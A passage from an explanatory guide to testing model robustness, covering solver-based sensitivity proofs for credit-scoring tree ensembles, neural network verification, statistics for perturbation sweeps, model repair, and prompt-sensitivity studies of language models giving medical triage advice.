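Changing the bill never changes the decision, whatever the credit limit. The proof covers every customer, including those nobody has tested. Changing the limit can flip the decision. For example, a customer with a bill of 10,000 has a total of 0.4 with a limit of 40,000 and −0.4 with a limit of 60,000. If the last leaf of tree 2 were 0.6 instead of 0.2, changing the bill could also flip the decision. For a customer with a limit of 150,000, the total would go from −0.9 to 0.1 when the bill reached 30,000, and the score would rise from 0.29 to 0.52.

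A hundred trees with 64 leaves each have 64¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, too many to check one by one. Instead, the tester turns the trees into linear equations and inequalities whose variables are 0 or 1. One variable, p₅₀, is 1 if the limit is under 50,000, and another, p₁₀₀, is 1 if it is under 100,000. The constraint p₅₀ ≤ p₁₀₀ rules out impossible pairs, such as the 0.9 leaf of tree 1 with the 0.2 leaf of tree 2. Each leaf also has a variable. Exactly one leaf variable per tree must be 1, and the path to that leaf must match the values of variables such as p₅₀ and p₁₀₀.

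To check whether the bill alone can flip a decision, the tester writes out the whole system twice, once for each of two customers. The customers must match in everything except the bill, and one total must be above zero and the other below. The solver first lets the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier. If this looser version has no solution, no such pair of customers exists. Otherwise, the solver fixes one variable at 0 and then at 1, and examines each case. The search ends with a pair of customers, a proof that there is none, or no answer in the time allowed.

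Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, built a faster tool for this question. They call a model sensitive to a set of variables F, with gap g, if two rows exist that differ only in F and have

f(x⁽¹⁾) ≥ 0.5 + g and f(x⁽²⁾) ≤ 0.5 − g

A lender with a threshold of 0.23 would use that value instead of 0.5. It corresponds to a total of about −1.21 before conversion into a probability.

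They proved that the problem is NP-hard even if each tree tests just one input, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast on every large model. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a target k. Each number gets its own tree, which adds the number to the total if a matching yes-or-no input is on. One more tree adds −k − 0.5 if the tested input is off and −k + 0.5 if it is on. The tested input can then change the sign of the total only if the numbers whose inputs are on add up to exactly k. A method that always answered the sensitivity question quickly would therefore also solve every subset-sum problem quickly.

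The solver can often take a shortcut. If no question on the way to a leaf involves the tested variable, either both rows reach that leaf or neither does. The tool adds this fact as a constraint and omits such leaves when it compares the two totals. It also has the solver look for the largest difference between the totals, which guides the search. Varshney and colleagues proved that the added constraints don't remove any valid pairs.

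The new tool solved all 1,290 test problems within the limit of an hour each. Each problem tested one variable in a model of incomes, credit risk, diabetes or another subject. An earlier method based on the same kind of equations ran out of time on 153 problems, and a tool from 2025 did so on 205. The new tool was on average about eight times as fast as the earlier method and five times as fast as the 2025 tool. For models with more than two classes, it was about 15 times as fast as the earlier method, which ran out of time on 256 of 538 problems.

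The paper gives the scale as up to 800 trees of depth 8, but its test models with 800 trees had a maximum depth of 5 or 6, and those with depth 8 had only 60 trees. Hall's first two credit models, with depths of 4 and 6, are within the range of depths tested, but the model in the second notebook, with a depth of 15, is far outside it.

### Keep the examples close to real data

A solver can choose any values for the unchanged variables, so it often returns unrealistic examples. When Varshney and colleagues tested whether changing a person's sex could flip a model's income prediction, the basic search returned an 86-year-old who worked 99 hours a week without pay and had large capital gains and losses.

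To get more realistic pairs, they count how many real rows fall between each pair of neighbouring thresholds and set the solver to favour intervals with many rows. Because this treats the variables as independent, they also search for boxes, defined by up to three variables, that contain no real rows, and exclude them from the solver's search. Together, the two techniques cut the average distance to the nearest real row from 0.57 to 0.17. For the income model, they produced the example of a self-employed 46-year-old who worked 50 hours a week and had no capital gains or losses.

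Even that pair isn't fully realistic. The person has a doctorate, but their numerical education code is the one the nearest real person has for a bachelor's degree, and the female version is recorded as a husband.

Forbidding empty boxes also weakens a proof. If the solver finds no pair, failures may still exist inside the forbidden boxes, and a future applicant could fall into one of those boxes. Preferring realistic rows avoids this problem, because the solver can still return an unrealistic pair if there is no other. A lender can therefore search every box when it wants a proof, and exclude the empty ones when it wants examples to show a credit officer.

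Checking the lender's limit on changes in the score takes one more step, because the score isn't a linear function of the trees' total. The curve that converts the total into a score is never steeper than 0.25, so if the solver proves that a permitted change never moves the total by more than 0.1, the score can't move by more than 0.025. This check is stricter than necessary for very low or high scores.

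### Prove it for a neural network

A neural network has no boxes to list, so most verifiers calculate bounds. Given a range for every input, they work out a range for each neuron in the first layer, then the next, until they have a range for the output. If that whole range meets the requirement, so does the output for any inputs within the given ranges.

These ranges can be much too wide. Suppose x is between −1 and 1, two neurons both calculate max(0, x), and the output is the difference between them. The output is always 0, but each neuron has a range of 0 to 1, so subtracting one range from the other gives −1 to 1. Better verifiers express each bound as a linear function of the inputs, which lets some of these errors cancel out. If the range is still too wide, they use branch and bound, which splits the problem, for example into x below 0 and x above 0, and calculates new bounds for each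 part.

Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in the 2026 contest combined these two techniques on graphics processors. The table gives some results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN:

| Network | Parameters | Requirement proved | Failure found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
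| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The VGG16 network has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but some of its tests changed only one pixel, while the transformer tests let every pixel change slightly. Transformers also contain operations whose outputs are harder to bound.

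Verifiers can have bugs. The tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid example, and even the winner gave one. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second and gave none. Anyone can check a reported failure by running the model on the reported input, but a false proof is much harder to detect. One tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. The organisers of that benchmark had removed nearly all the cases with known failures, so a tool that always answered "proved" would have looked just as good. A team should therefore try its verifier on models with known failures before trusting its proofs.

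### What the results establish

As with hand-picked cases, one confirmed failure is enough to refute a requirement that allows none. A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence that the requirement holds. SuperSimple found none on SoundnessBench, a result compatible with at least 45 failures. Even after a million guided runs without a failure, the lender can't apply the 3/n bound on the failure rate, because that bound requires random draws. To support a claim about the rate, the lender has to run a separate random sweep.

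A proof covers every row in the stated set, but nothing outside it. Webb and colleagues tracked a network as it was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel. After about 20 rounds, its resistance to changes of 0.3 began to fall. A proof for the smaller changes would not have revealed this. Likewise, a proof that covers every recorded repayment status doesn't cover a missing one. Retraining also produces a new model, which needs a new proof.

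### Whether worst cases matter in practice

A critic may object that a solver can always find some absurd customer whom the model treats badly, and that fixing the model for people who will never apply wastes effort and may make it less accurate. Webb and colleagues partly agree, arguing that a network with no failures is unrealistic for many uses, and that knowing the probability of a failure is more useful than knowing only that one exists. But they make an exception when an opponent chooses the inputs. A fraudster needs only one combination that works and can use it repeatedly, however rarely honest applicants would produce it.

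Rare failures also become likely when a model is used often enough. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that language models are tested on many orders of magnitude fewer inputs than they eventually receive in use, so behaviour that never appeared in testing may appear later. Wu and Hilton add that a change in the distribution of inputs can make the worst cases much more common. For example, a recession might have this effect on a lender's model.

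For a tree model, the lender can check how much a failure matters. The solver's answer identifies a box of rows with the same scores, so the lender can count how many past customers fall inside it. If none of 30,000 randomly drawn customers do, the share of applicants like these customers who fall in the box is probably below 1 in 10,000. That could still mean up to 100 people in every million applications. If wrongly refusing them would be serious, the lender should fix the model or send everyone in the box to a credit officer.

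## Turn the raw results into a finding

A sweep over 10,000 customers, with 100 perturbed copies of each, leaves the lender with a million score differences. Nobody can read them all, so the lender has to summarise them, and every summary leaves something out. These are invented results for small changes to the bills:

| Group | Customers | Average change in score | Copies that flip | Customers with at least one flip |
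|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established customers | 9,500 | 0.004 | 0.2% | 1% |
| New customers | 500 | 0.030 | 20% | 60% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 0.0053 | 1.2% | 4% |

One in five small changes to a new customer's bills reverses the lender's decision. The overall average still makes the model look stable, at about a fifth of the lender's limit of 0.025, because new customers are only a twentieth of the total and barely affect it. An average of signed changes would be even more misleading, because a rise of 0.1 and a fall of 0.1 cancel out.

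Percentiles can miss the problem too. The new customers' 10,000 flipped copies are 1 per cent of the million. Even if they are the largest changes in the sweep, the 95th percentile is below all of them. The lender has to look at a higher percentile, such as the 99.5th, or calculate results for each group separately.

The flip rate by copy estimates how often a data error would change a decision, while the flip rate by customer is the share of customers for whom at least one tested error would. The rate by customer rises with the number of copies the tester makes. If each copy of a customer has a 1 per cent chance of flipping, 10 copies will reveal a flip for about 10 per cent of such customers, and 100 copies for about 63 per cent. The largest change per customer also grows with the number of copies, so a report should always state how many were made.

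The choice of summary may matter less for comparing models than for judging a single model. Prakash R and colleagues summarised their results by the average, root-mean-square and largest change, and the ranking of the three models was mostly the same across these summaries.

### A flat average can hide opposite responses

Testers often plot a partial dependence curve, which shows how the average score changes with one variable. They set the variable to the same value in every row, average the scores, and repeat for other values. The average scores given earlier for each repayment status are an example.

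Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, show how such a curve can mislead. They generated 1,000 rows from

y = 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂·I(x₃ ≥ 0) + random noise

where I(x₃ ≥ 0) is 1 if x₃ is at least zero and 0 otherwise, and each input is spread evenly between −1 and 1. When x₃ is negative, y falls by 5 for every unit of x₂. Otherwise it rises by 5. Each case covers half the rows, so the two slopes cancel. A boosted-tree model trained on these rows had an almost flat partial dependence curve for x₂, although x₂ strongly affected every prediction.

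The remedy is to draw a separate curve for each row, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. In this example, the ICE curves split into a rising group and a falling group. The curves for a model of Boston house prices split in a similar way, though less neatly. The average curve for the age of the homes was largely flat, but the predicted price tended to rise with age in areas where homes had many rooms and fall where they had fewer.

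Curves that start at different heights are hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues subtract each curve's starting value. If the variable doesn't interact with any other, the shifted curves all coincide. With thousands of customers the plot becomes unreadable, but the lender can count how many curves rise and how many fall, and check which customers are in each group.

ICE curves still change only one variable at a time. According to *RHALE* (2023), they share the limitations of partial dependence when variables are correlated, because parts of a curve may describe customers who could not exist. They also show only the interactions that occur among the chosen rows. Hall's eleven curves had similar shapes, yet the grid around one customer later suggested interactions.

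### A million copies are not a million tests

Copies of the same customer tend to give the same result. If a customer's score is far from the threshold, there may be no flips among the copies, and the thousandth copy adds almost no information beyond the first few.

Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two copies of the same row, and let σ² be the variance of a single result. The sum of m copies has m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

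σ²·[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

If the tests were independent, it would be σ²/m. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses to calculate how many students a trial needs when whole seminar groups receive the same teaching. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent tests that would be equally informative.

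With 100 rows, 10,000 copies of each and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9,999 × 0.2, or about 2,001. The million runs are therefore worth about 500 independent tests. Other designs do far better:

| Rows | Copies per row | Total runs | Equivalent independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 357 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 3,571 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 48,077 |

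n rows can never provide more information than n/ρ independent tests, however many copies the tester makes. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this limit with a planned trial of support for breastfeeding mothers. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 50 per cent, the trial needed 385 women in each arm if their outcomes were independent. With a ρ of 0.07, it needed at least 385 × 0.07, or 27, midwifery teams per arm. Only 20 were available, so no number of women per team would have been enough.

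Even a small correlation matters when there are many copies. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* calculates that with a ρ of 0.01, the true standard error is 1.4 times the naive one for 100 observations per cluster and 3.3 times for 1,000. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a similar gap in real results from DROP, a reading test that asks language models several questions about each passage. The standard error was 0.44 points if the questions counted as independent and 1.34 points when Miller allowed for the shared passages.

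### An interval from whole rows

The lender can get a valid confidence interval by resampling whole customers, a form of bootstrapping. Suppose it has 100 customers with 10,000 copies each. For ten of them, 22 per cent of the copies flip, and for the other 90, none do. The overall flip rate is 2.2 per cent. Dividing the variance of the customers' flip rates, 0.0044, by 0.022 × 0.978 gives a ρ of about 0.2.

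The lender draws 100 customers at random from the original 100, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the flip rate across all the copies of each customer drawn. It repeats this several thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the rates. In this example, the rate depends only on how many flip-prone customers are drawn. That number is between 5 and 16 in the middle 95 per cent of samples, which gives an interval from 1.1 to 3.5 per cent. Treating the million copies as independent would have given an interval from 2.17 to 2.23 per cent.

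Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages, and here a formula works nearly as well. Dividing the standard deviation of the customers' flip rates, 0.066, by √100 gives a standard error of 0.0066 and an interval from 0.9 to 3.5 per cent. Bootstrapping is more useful for percentiles and other summaries that have no simple formula. If the lender sampled by stratum, it has to resample within each stratum and apply the same weights as before.

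Neither method works well with few rows. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed for a 5 per cent false alarm rate raise false alarms 8 to 12 per cent of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such formulas below a few hundred data points.

Both methods fail if no copy flips, because the interval then runs from zero to zero. The lender can instead count each customer as one test, which passes only if none of that customer's copies flips. With 100 randomly chosen customers and no failures, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 3 per cent for the failure rate. Applying the rule to the million copies would have given a limit of three in a million.

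### When to add rows and when to add perturbations

If the lender wants to know how often decisions flip among all its customers, it should usually add rows. The best number of copies depends on the cost of a new row compared with another run. If a new row costs C times as much as a run, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from about

m = √(C·(1 − ρ)/ρ)

copies per row. With a ρ of 0.2 and a C of 25, that is 10 copies.

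More perturbations help when the question is about particular customers, such as how far a given applicant's score can move, or when the lender has tested every row it cares about. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the fixed set is narrower because it doesn't have to account for how the tester chose the questions.

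The formula for m assumes that each row gets its own random changes. If the lender applies the same five recession scenarios to every customer, adding customers won't show what a sixth scenario would do. The variance of the average result is then

A/n + B/v + D/(nv)

for n rows and v perturbations, where A is the variance due to rows, B the variance due to perturbations, and D the variance due to particular combinations of the two. More rows don't reduce B/v at all.

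Studies of language models often apply the same few rewordings to every question, and they have reached opposite conclusions about where to spend the budget. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, differences between questions accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance and wording for less than 3 per cent. The best plan was to use every available question before adding wordings. But *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) found that in simulated consumer surveys, spending most of the budget on rewordings was best in nearly every setting. Messing recommends a small pilot to find the largest source of variance.

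### False alarms

With 23 inputs and 50 groups of customers, the lender can make 1,150 comparisons between a group and everyone else. If no group is more sensitive than the rest, a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate will flag about 58 of these comparisons.

The worst group will also look worse than it is. Suppose each group has 40 customers in the sweep and every customer has a 5 per cent chance of showing a flip. There is then an even chance that at least one group will have flips for six or more customers. That is at least 15 per cent of the group, or three times the true rate.

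Statisticians correct for this by setting a stricter threshold for each comparison's p-value. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the group were no different. Suppose five comparisons give the p-values below.

| p-value | Holm's limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 0.019 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
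| 0.045 | 0.0250 | 0.04 |
| 0.200 | 0.0500 | 0.05 |

Four of the five p-values are below 0.05 before correction. Holm's method goes down the list and stops at the first p-value above its limit, so it keeps two results. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5 per cent. The Benjamini–Hochberg method keeps every result down to the last p-value within its limit, so it keeps three. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings, which is usually a better aim when the lender is looking for suspects to investigate.

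The correction has to count every comparison the lender made. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore corrects across all of a user's comparisons, including those the user might prefer not to report. The p-values must also come from whole rows. If the lender counts copies of a row as independent, trivial differences will produce tiny p-values that no correction can fix.

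A simpler safeguard is to set aside half the rows before the sweep. The lender searches the first half freely, picks perhaps five suspicious groups, and tests only those on the second half. It then has five comparisons to correct for instead of 1,150, and the new flip rates aren't inflated by the search. A group that stood out by luck will usually fall back towards the average in the second half. If a group is small, the lender may need to collect more rows from it for the second test.

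None of this applies to a requirement that allows no failures, which a single reproducible failure still breaks.

### From a failure to its cause

The first step with any failure is to reproduce it. The lender runs the saved base row and its perturbed copy through the same version of the model and compares the scores with the recorded ones. For a credit model, the new and recorded scores should match exactly. If they don't, the fault may be in the test code, as it was when Hall compared scores from two different models.

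Thousands of failures may have a single cause, so the next step is to group them. Besides comparing distributions, Prakash R and colleagues trained a small decision tree to predict how unstable each customer's score was. The questions at the top of such a tree describe which customers have unstable scores. The main suspected cause in their boosted-tree model was the latest bill when they used the same amount of noise for everyone, but the latest repayment status when they used less noise where customers' values were close together. Correlated variables can also stand in for one another in the tree, so the researchers then perturbed each suspected variable on its own.

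The lender then has to decide whether the model's response is justified. Prakash R and colleagues counted how often each customer's score changed direction as a variable rose. The average score changed sharply as the amount paid in August rose, which may be a real signal. But the most unstable customers' scores also changed direction many times.

Comparing perturbed scores with real outcomes can mislead. Hall set the latest repayment status to two months late for every test customer. Among those who had not defaulted, the average error, −ln(1 − score), rose from about 0.17 with a status of 0 to 0.81. Hall took this as evidence that the model relies too heavily on that variable, even though these customers had repaid with their actual records, not after a two-month delay.

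### Repair the model

The right repair depends on the cause. If the score moves in the wrong direction, the lender can retrain the model with a monotonicity constraint. Prakash R and colleagues suggest this for their boosted trees but did not try it. Someone who understands the variable has to choose the direction of the constraint. Hall took each direction from the sign of the variable's correlation with default, even for the April bill, where the correlation was only −0.005. The resulting model can never assign a customer a higher risk because of a larger bill, which is hard to defend when the customer is close to their credit limit.

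If a variable shouldn't affect the decision, the lender can remove it, though the model may then rely on related variables instead. If the model behaves erratically where it had few training examples, more data from similar customers may help. When no repair is good enough, the lender can send the affected customers to a credit officer.

Hall also suggests sending known adversarial rows to a review queue. A rule that covers the whole region, such as referring anyone whose recorded payment exceeds their credit limit, is much harder to evade than a list of exact rows, which a fraudster could get around by changing a payment by one dollar.

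### Retest on new rows

A repaired model can pass every test it used to fail and still have the same fault. Suppose a model's score jumps by 0.06 when the latest bill reaches 30,000 dollars. The lender saves a failing test that raises a bill from 29,000 to 30,500, then retrains the model, which moves the jump to 31,500. The saved test now passes, but the score still jumps by 0.06 for a customer whose bill rises from 31,000 to 32,000.

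In some of the experiments described earlier, repairing a model for some cases did not repair it for others. Webb and colleagues' network eventually became less resistant to large pixel changes as they trained it to resist small ones, and Chen and Ye's first constrained model still lowered the predicted risk when a short delay became longer.

The lender should therefore run the saved tests, then repeat the sweep with new perturbations on rows that were not used to find or repair the fault. The new sweep should cover every requirement, including the minimum responses. The lender should also recheck accuracy.

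Test rows count as fresh for only one round of testing. A repaired model that still fails for 1 per cent of customers has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test on 299 random customers. If the lender tries five equally faulty repairs, each on a new sample of 299, the chance that at least one passes is 23 per cent. Reusing the same 299 customers is riskier, because the lender can adjust each repair to the failures it has just seen.

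Public leaderboards for language models have a similar problem. Messing cites evidence that developers have tried several versions of a model and published the best result. In Messing's analysis, averaging over more varied test conditions reduced the potential for such gaming by about 43 per cent. A lender can protect itself by setting aside one group of customers until it has chosen the final repair, then testing on that group once.

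## Run a sweep on a language model

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to read patients' messages and advise each patient either to stay at home or to see a clinician. A row is now a message instead of a credit record, and the tester can change variables such as these:

| Variable | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Wording | "I've had a rash for three days" becomes "A rash appeared three days ago" |
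| Format | The message is all in capitals or has extra line breaks |
| Order of options | The prompt lists "see a clinician" before "stay at home" instead of after it |
| Irrelevant details | The patient adds that they are writing from a train |
| Attributes of the person | A woman of 40 becomes a man of 40 |

Varying any of these should usually leave the advice unchanged, though a patient's sex is relevant to some complaints. The hospital also needs the advice to change when a message adds a serious symptom, such as "and I can't breathe". The designs for covering combinations still work. With five versions of each of the five variables, every message has 3,125 versions, but 25 are enough to cover every pairing of values for any two variables.

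Sweeping a language model is harder than sweeping the credit model in two ways. The first is that text has no natural range or measure of distance. A hospital can't test every "small" change to a message the way a lender can test every change of up to 3,000 dollars to a bill. Deleting two characters turns "I can't breathe" into "I can breathe", while "I'm struggling for air" shares hardly any words with the original but means much the same. The tester therefore has to list the kinds of change to try, and the results apply only to those kinds.

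A language model can also give different advice in response to the same message, because it usually picks each next word at random according to a set of probabilities. The credit model, by contrast, always gives the same row the same score.

### Measure the noise first

A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most probable next word and repeat its answer exactly. In practice, tiny rounding differences in the provider's computers can change which of two almost equally probable words the model picks.

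The size of this noise varies a lot. *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of models that write software, compared two equivalent runs at temperature 0 and found that 113 of 980 tasks (11.5 per cent) switched between pass and fail. For a second model, the figure was 12.7 per cent. But *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that only 0.7 to 2.7 per cent of items changed across reruns on three systems. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), flips between two runs ranged from 0 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The hospital therefore has to measure the noise of its own model on its own messages.

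In an invented example, the hospital runs each of 1,000 messages through the model twice and a reworded version of each once. It then checks which answers differ from the first run.

| Answers that differ from the first run | Messages |
|---|---|
| Neither | 877 |
| Only the repeat of the original | 21 |
| Only the reworded version | 81 |
| Both | 21 |

Rewording appears to change the advice for 102 messages, or 10.2 per cent, but repeating the original also changes it for 42, or 4.2 per cent. Subtracting this noise leaves 6.0 percentage points as the effect of rewording. For the confidence interval, each message scores 1 if only the reworded version changes the advice, −1 if only the repeat does, and 0 otherwise. These scores have a standard deviation of 0.314, which gives an interval from 4.1 to 7.9 points.

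This subtraction has a blind spot. Let p be the probability that the original message gets the advice to see a clinician, and q the probability for the reworded version. Two runs of the original differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and the original differs from the reworded version with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the first from the second gives

(q − p)(1 − 2p)

If p is 0.5, this is zero whatever q is. A rewording could change the answer from "stay at home" half the time to "stay at home" every time, and the hospital would see no effect. To avoid this, the hospital can also run the reworded version twice and subtract the average of the two noise rates. The result is (p − q)², which is zero only if p and q are equal. In this example it is 0.25.

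Noise matters less when the tester compares averages. If the model recommends seeing a clinician for 40 per cent of the original messages and 34 per cent of the reworded ones, noise makes both figures less precise but doesn't systematically widen the gap between them. However, changes in opposite directions cancel out in the averages, so the tester also needs the flip rate.

The timing of the runs matters too. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* points out that two runs aren't enough to distinguish a bad period at the provider from a model that is always noisy. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) measured noise by running 50 prompts 30 times each on four model settings, all within one day. It mixed runs from the four settings together so that any trouble at the provider would affect them all.

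Taking the majority answer from three runs reduces random disagreement only modestly. If a model recommends a clinician 70 per cent of the time, two single answers disagree 42 per cent of the time and two majority answers 34 per cent. Using the majority also tests a steadier system than the one patients will use, unless the hospital takes a majority when it advises them too.

### How much format mattered in 2023

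In the best-known early study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only details of prompt format that no reader would care about: capital letters, spacing, the numbering of options, and separators such as colons and line breaks. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks that involved choosing or classifying. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta.

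Format could also change which model looked better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14 per cent chance that it trailed by at least 2 points in another. Using larger models, adding more worked examples to the prompt and training models to follow instructions did not eliminate the problem.

Testing ten formats gives only a lower bound on the gap. To search more formats at low cost, Sclar and colleagues tested each one on small batches of questions and ran most of their tests on those that seemed likely to be the best or the worst. Across 320 formats for GPT-3.5, they found a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, at an average cost of less than 10 dollars per task.

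Rewording the prompts had similar effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews an early study of 20 models and 39 tasks, with more than 6.5 million test instances, in which rewording changed both the models' scores and their ranking. In another study, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points higher with the best prompt than with the worst.

### Some of the sensitivity came from the scoring

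A model can give the right answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 prompt templates for each. They compared rule-based scoring with scoring by another language model, which was given the correct answer and judged whether the reply meant the same thing.

The difference was very large for Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, on a multiple-choice science test. The rule-based method used only the probability the model assigned to each option, much as Sclar and colleagues had in their main results. With this method, Gemma's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of the four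 open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. In mathematics, where the rules could recognise equivalent expressions, rule-based scoring was about as stable as the judge.

Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are more robust than earlier work suggested. That is fair for average accuracy but less reassuring for individual answers. When people graded answers to 50 questions from each set, only 73 per cent of the questions were answered correctly under all 12 templates or incorrectly under all 12. On a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52 per cent. Average accuracy stays the same if a new wording breaks as many answers as it fixes. This may not matter to a researcher who is ranking models, but it would matter to a patient who got wrong advice because of the wording.

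Evidence from 2026 suggests that prompt sensitivity has shrunk but not disappeared. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open models and found that larger size, fine-tuning and worked examples all reduced it. But Chen and colleagues found that harmless prompt changes made scores vary 11 to 58 times as much as reruns did.

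*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) tested 132,000 prompt variants and found that prompts that gave better results also gave more consistent ones. Precise technical terms and explicit instructions helped. Better prompts may be more consistent partly because a score near 100 per cent has little room to vary.

### Sweeps of medical advice

Medicine has some of the largest published sweeps. In an April 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency department cases. According to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a statement from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, they gave each case 32 patient backgrounds and kept the clinical details the same. The 288,000 combinations of model, case and background produced more than 1.7 million recommendations.

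The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as high-income. They recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that these patterns appeared in all nine models and remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Random noise is an unlikely explanation, because it would not systematically favour one label over another across 1,000 cases. However, the 1.7 million recommendations come from only those 1,000 cases.

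In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested how the way patients write affects the advice that language models give. They changed messages from cancer patients and from a Reddit forum in nine ways and gave them to four models, including GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B. They report using 225 messages, although the counts for the two sources add up to 208. They ran every version three times at a temperature of 0.7 and compared the changes in advice with those from rerunning the unchanged messages.

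The table shows the results for whether the patient should manage the problem at home. All figures are percentage points above the rerun baseline, averaged over the four models.

| Change to the message | Made by | Extra changes in advice | Extra changes towards less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | Language model | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Uncertain language | Language model | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Gender swapped | Language model | 7.8 | 5.2 |
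| Gender removed | Language model | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Typing errors | Simple rule | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Exclamation marks | Simple rule | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Extra spaces | Simple rule | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| All lower case | Simple rule | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| All capitals | Simple rule | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Writing in lower case mostly pushed the advice towards less care. With colourful language, about half the extra changes were towards less care and half towards more. Overall accuracy did not change on these messages, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The models are now several generations old, and the figures may not hold for current ones.

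A second baseline of harmless paraphrases is needed to tell whether colourful language has a special effect or any rewording would do the same. Rerunning the original message can't separate the two. In the hospital's example, neutral rewording flips 10.2 per cent of the answers. If colourful rewording flips 14.2 per cent, only the extra 4 percentage points are due to the colourful tone. *Compared to What?* (2026) applied both baselines to medical messages. Colourful and uncertain language changed the answers more than rerunning did, on all three questions and for both models tested. Only some effects of the targeted changes were distinguishable from those of the paraphrases.

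### Newer models and smaller effects

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller sweep on ChatGPT Health soon after OpenAI launched it in January 2026. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, they wrote 60 cases and varied the patient's race, sex, barriers to care, and whether the patient reported a misleading opinion, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. Each of these four variables had two versions, which gave 16 combinations, and the researchers ran every case once with each combination, for a total of 960 responses.

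When doctors considered two levels of urgency reasonable, the misleading opinion raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3 to 13.3 per cent. The 3.3 per cent includes run-to-run noise, so the 10-percentage-point difference is a fair estimate of the effect. Of the 32 changes that followed a misleading opinion, 30 were still acceptable to the doctors.

Race and sex had no significant effect, but the sample was too small to rule one out. The difference between Black and white patients in how often the system underestimated urgency could have been anywhere from about −8 to +14 percentage points.

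The finding that drew most attention was that the system underestimated 52 per cent of emergencies. That figure comes from 64 responses to only two scenarios, an asthma attack and a complication of diabetes, and 28 of the 33 errors were in the asthma scenario. The system made no such errors in 128 further responses about strokes and other textbook emergencies.

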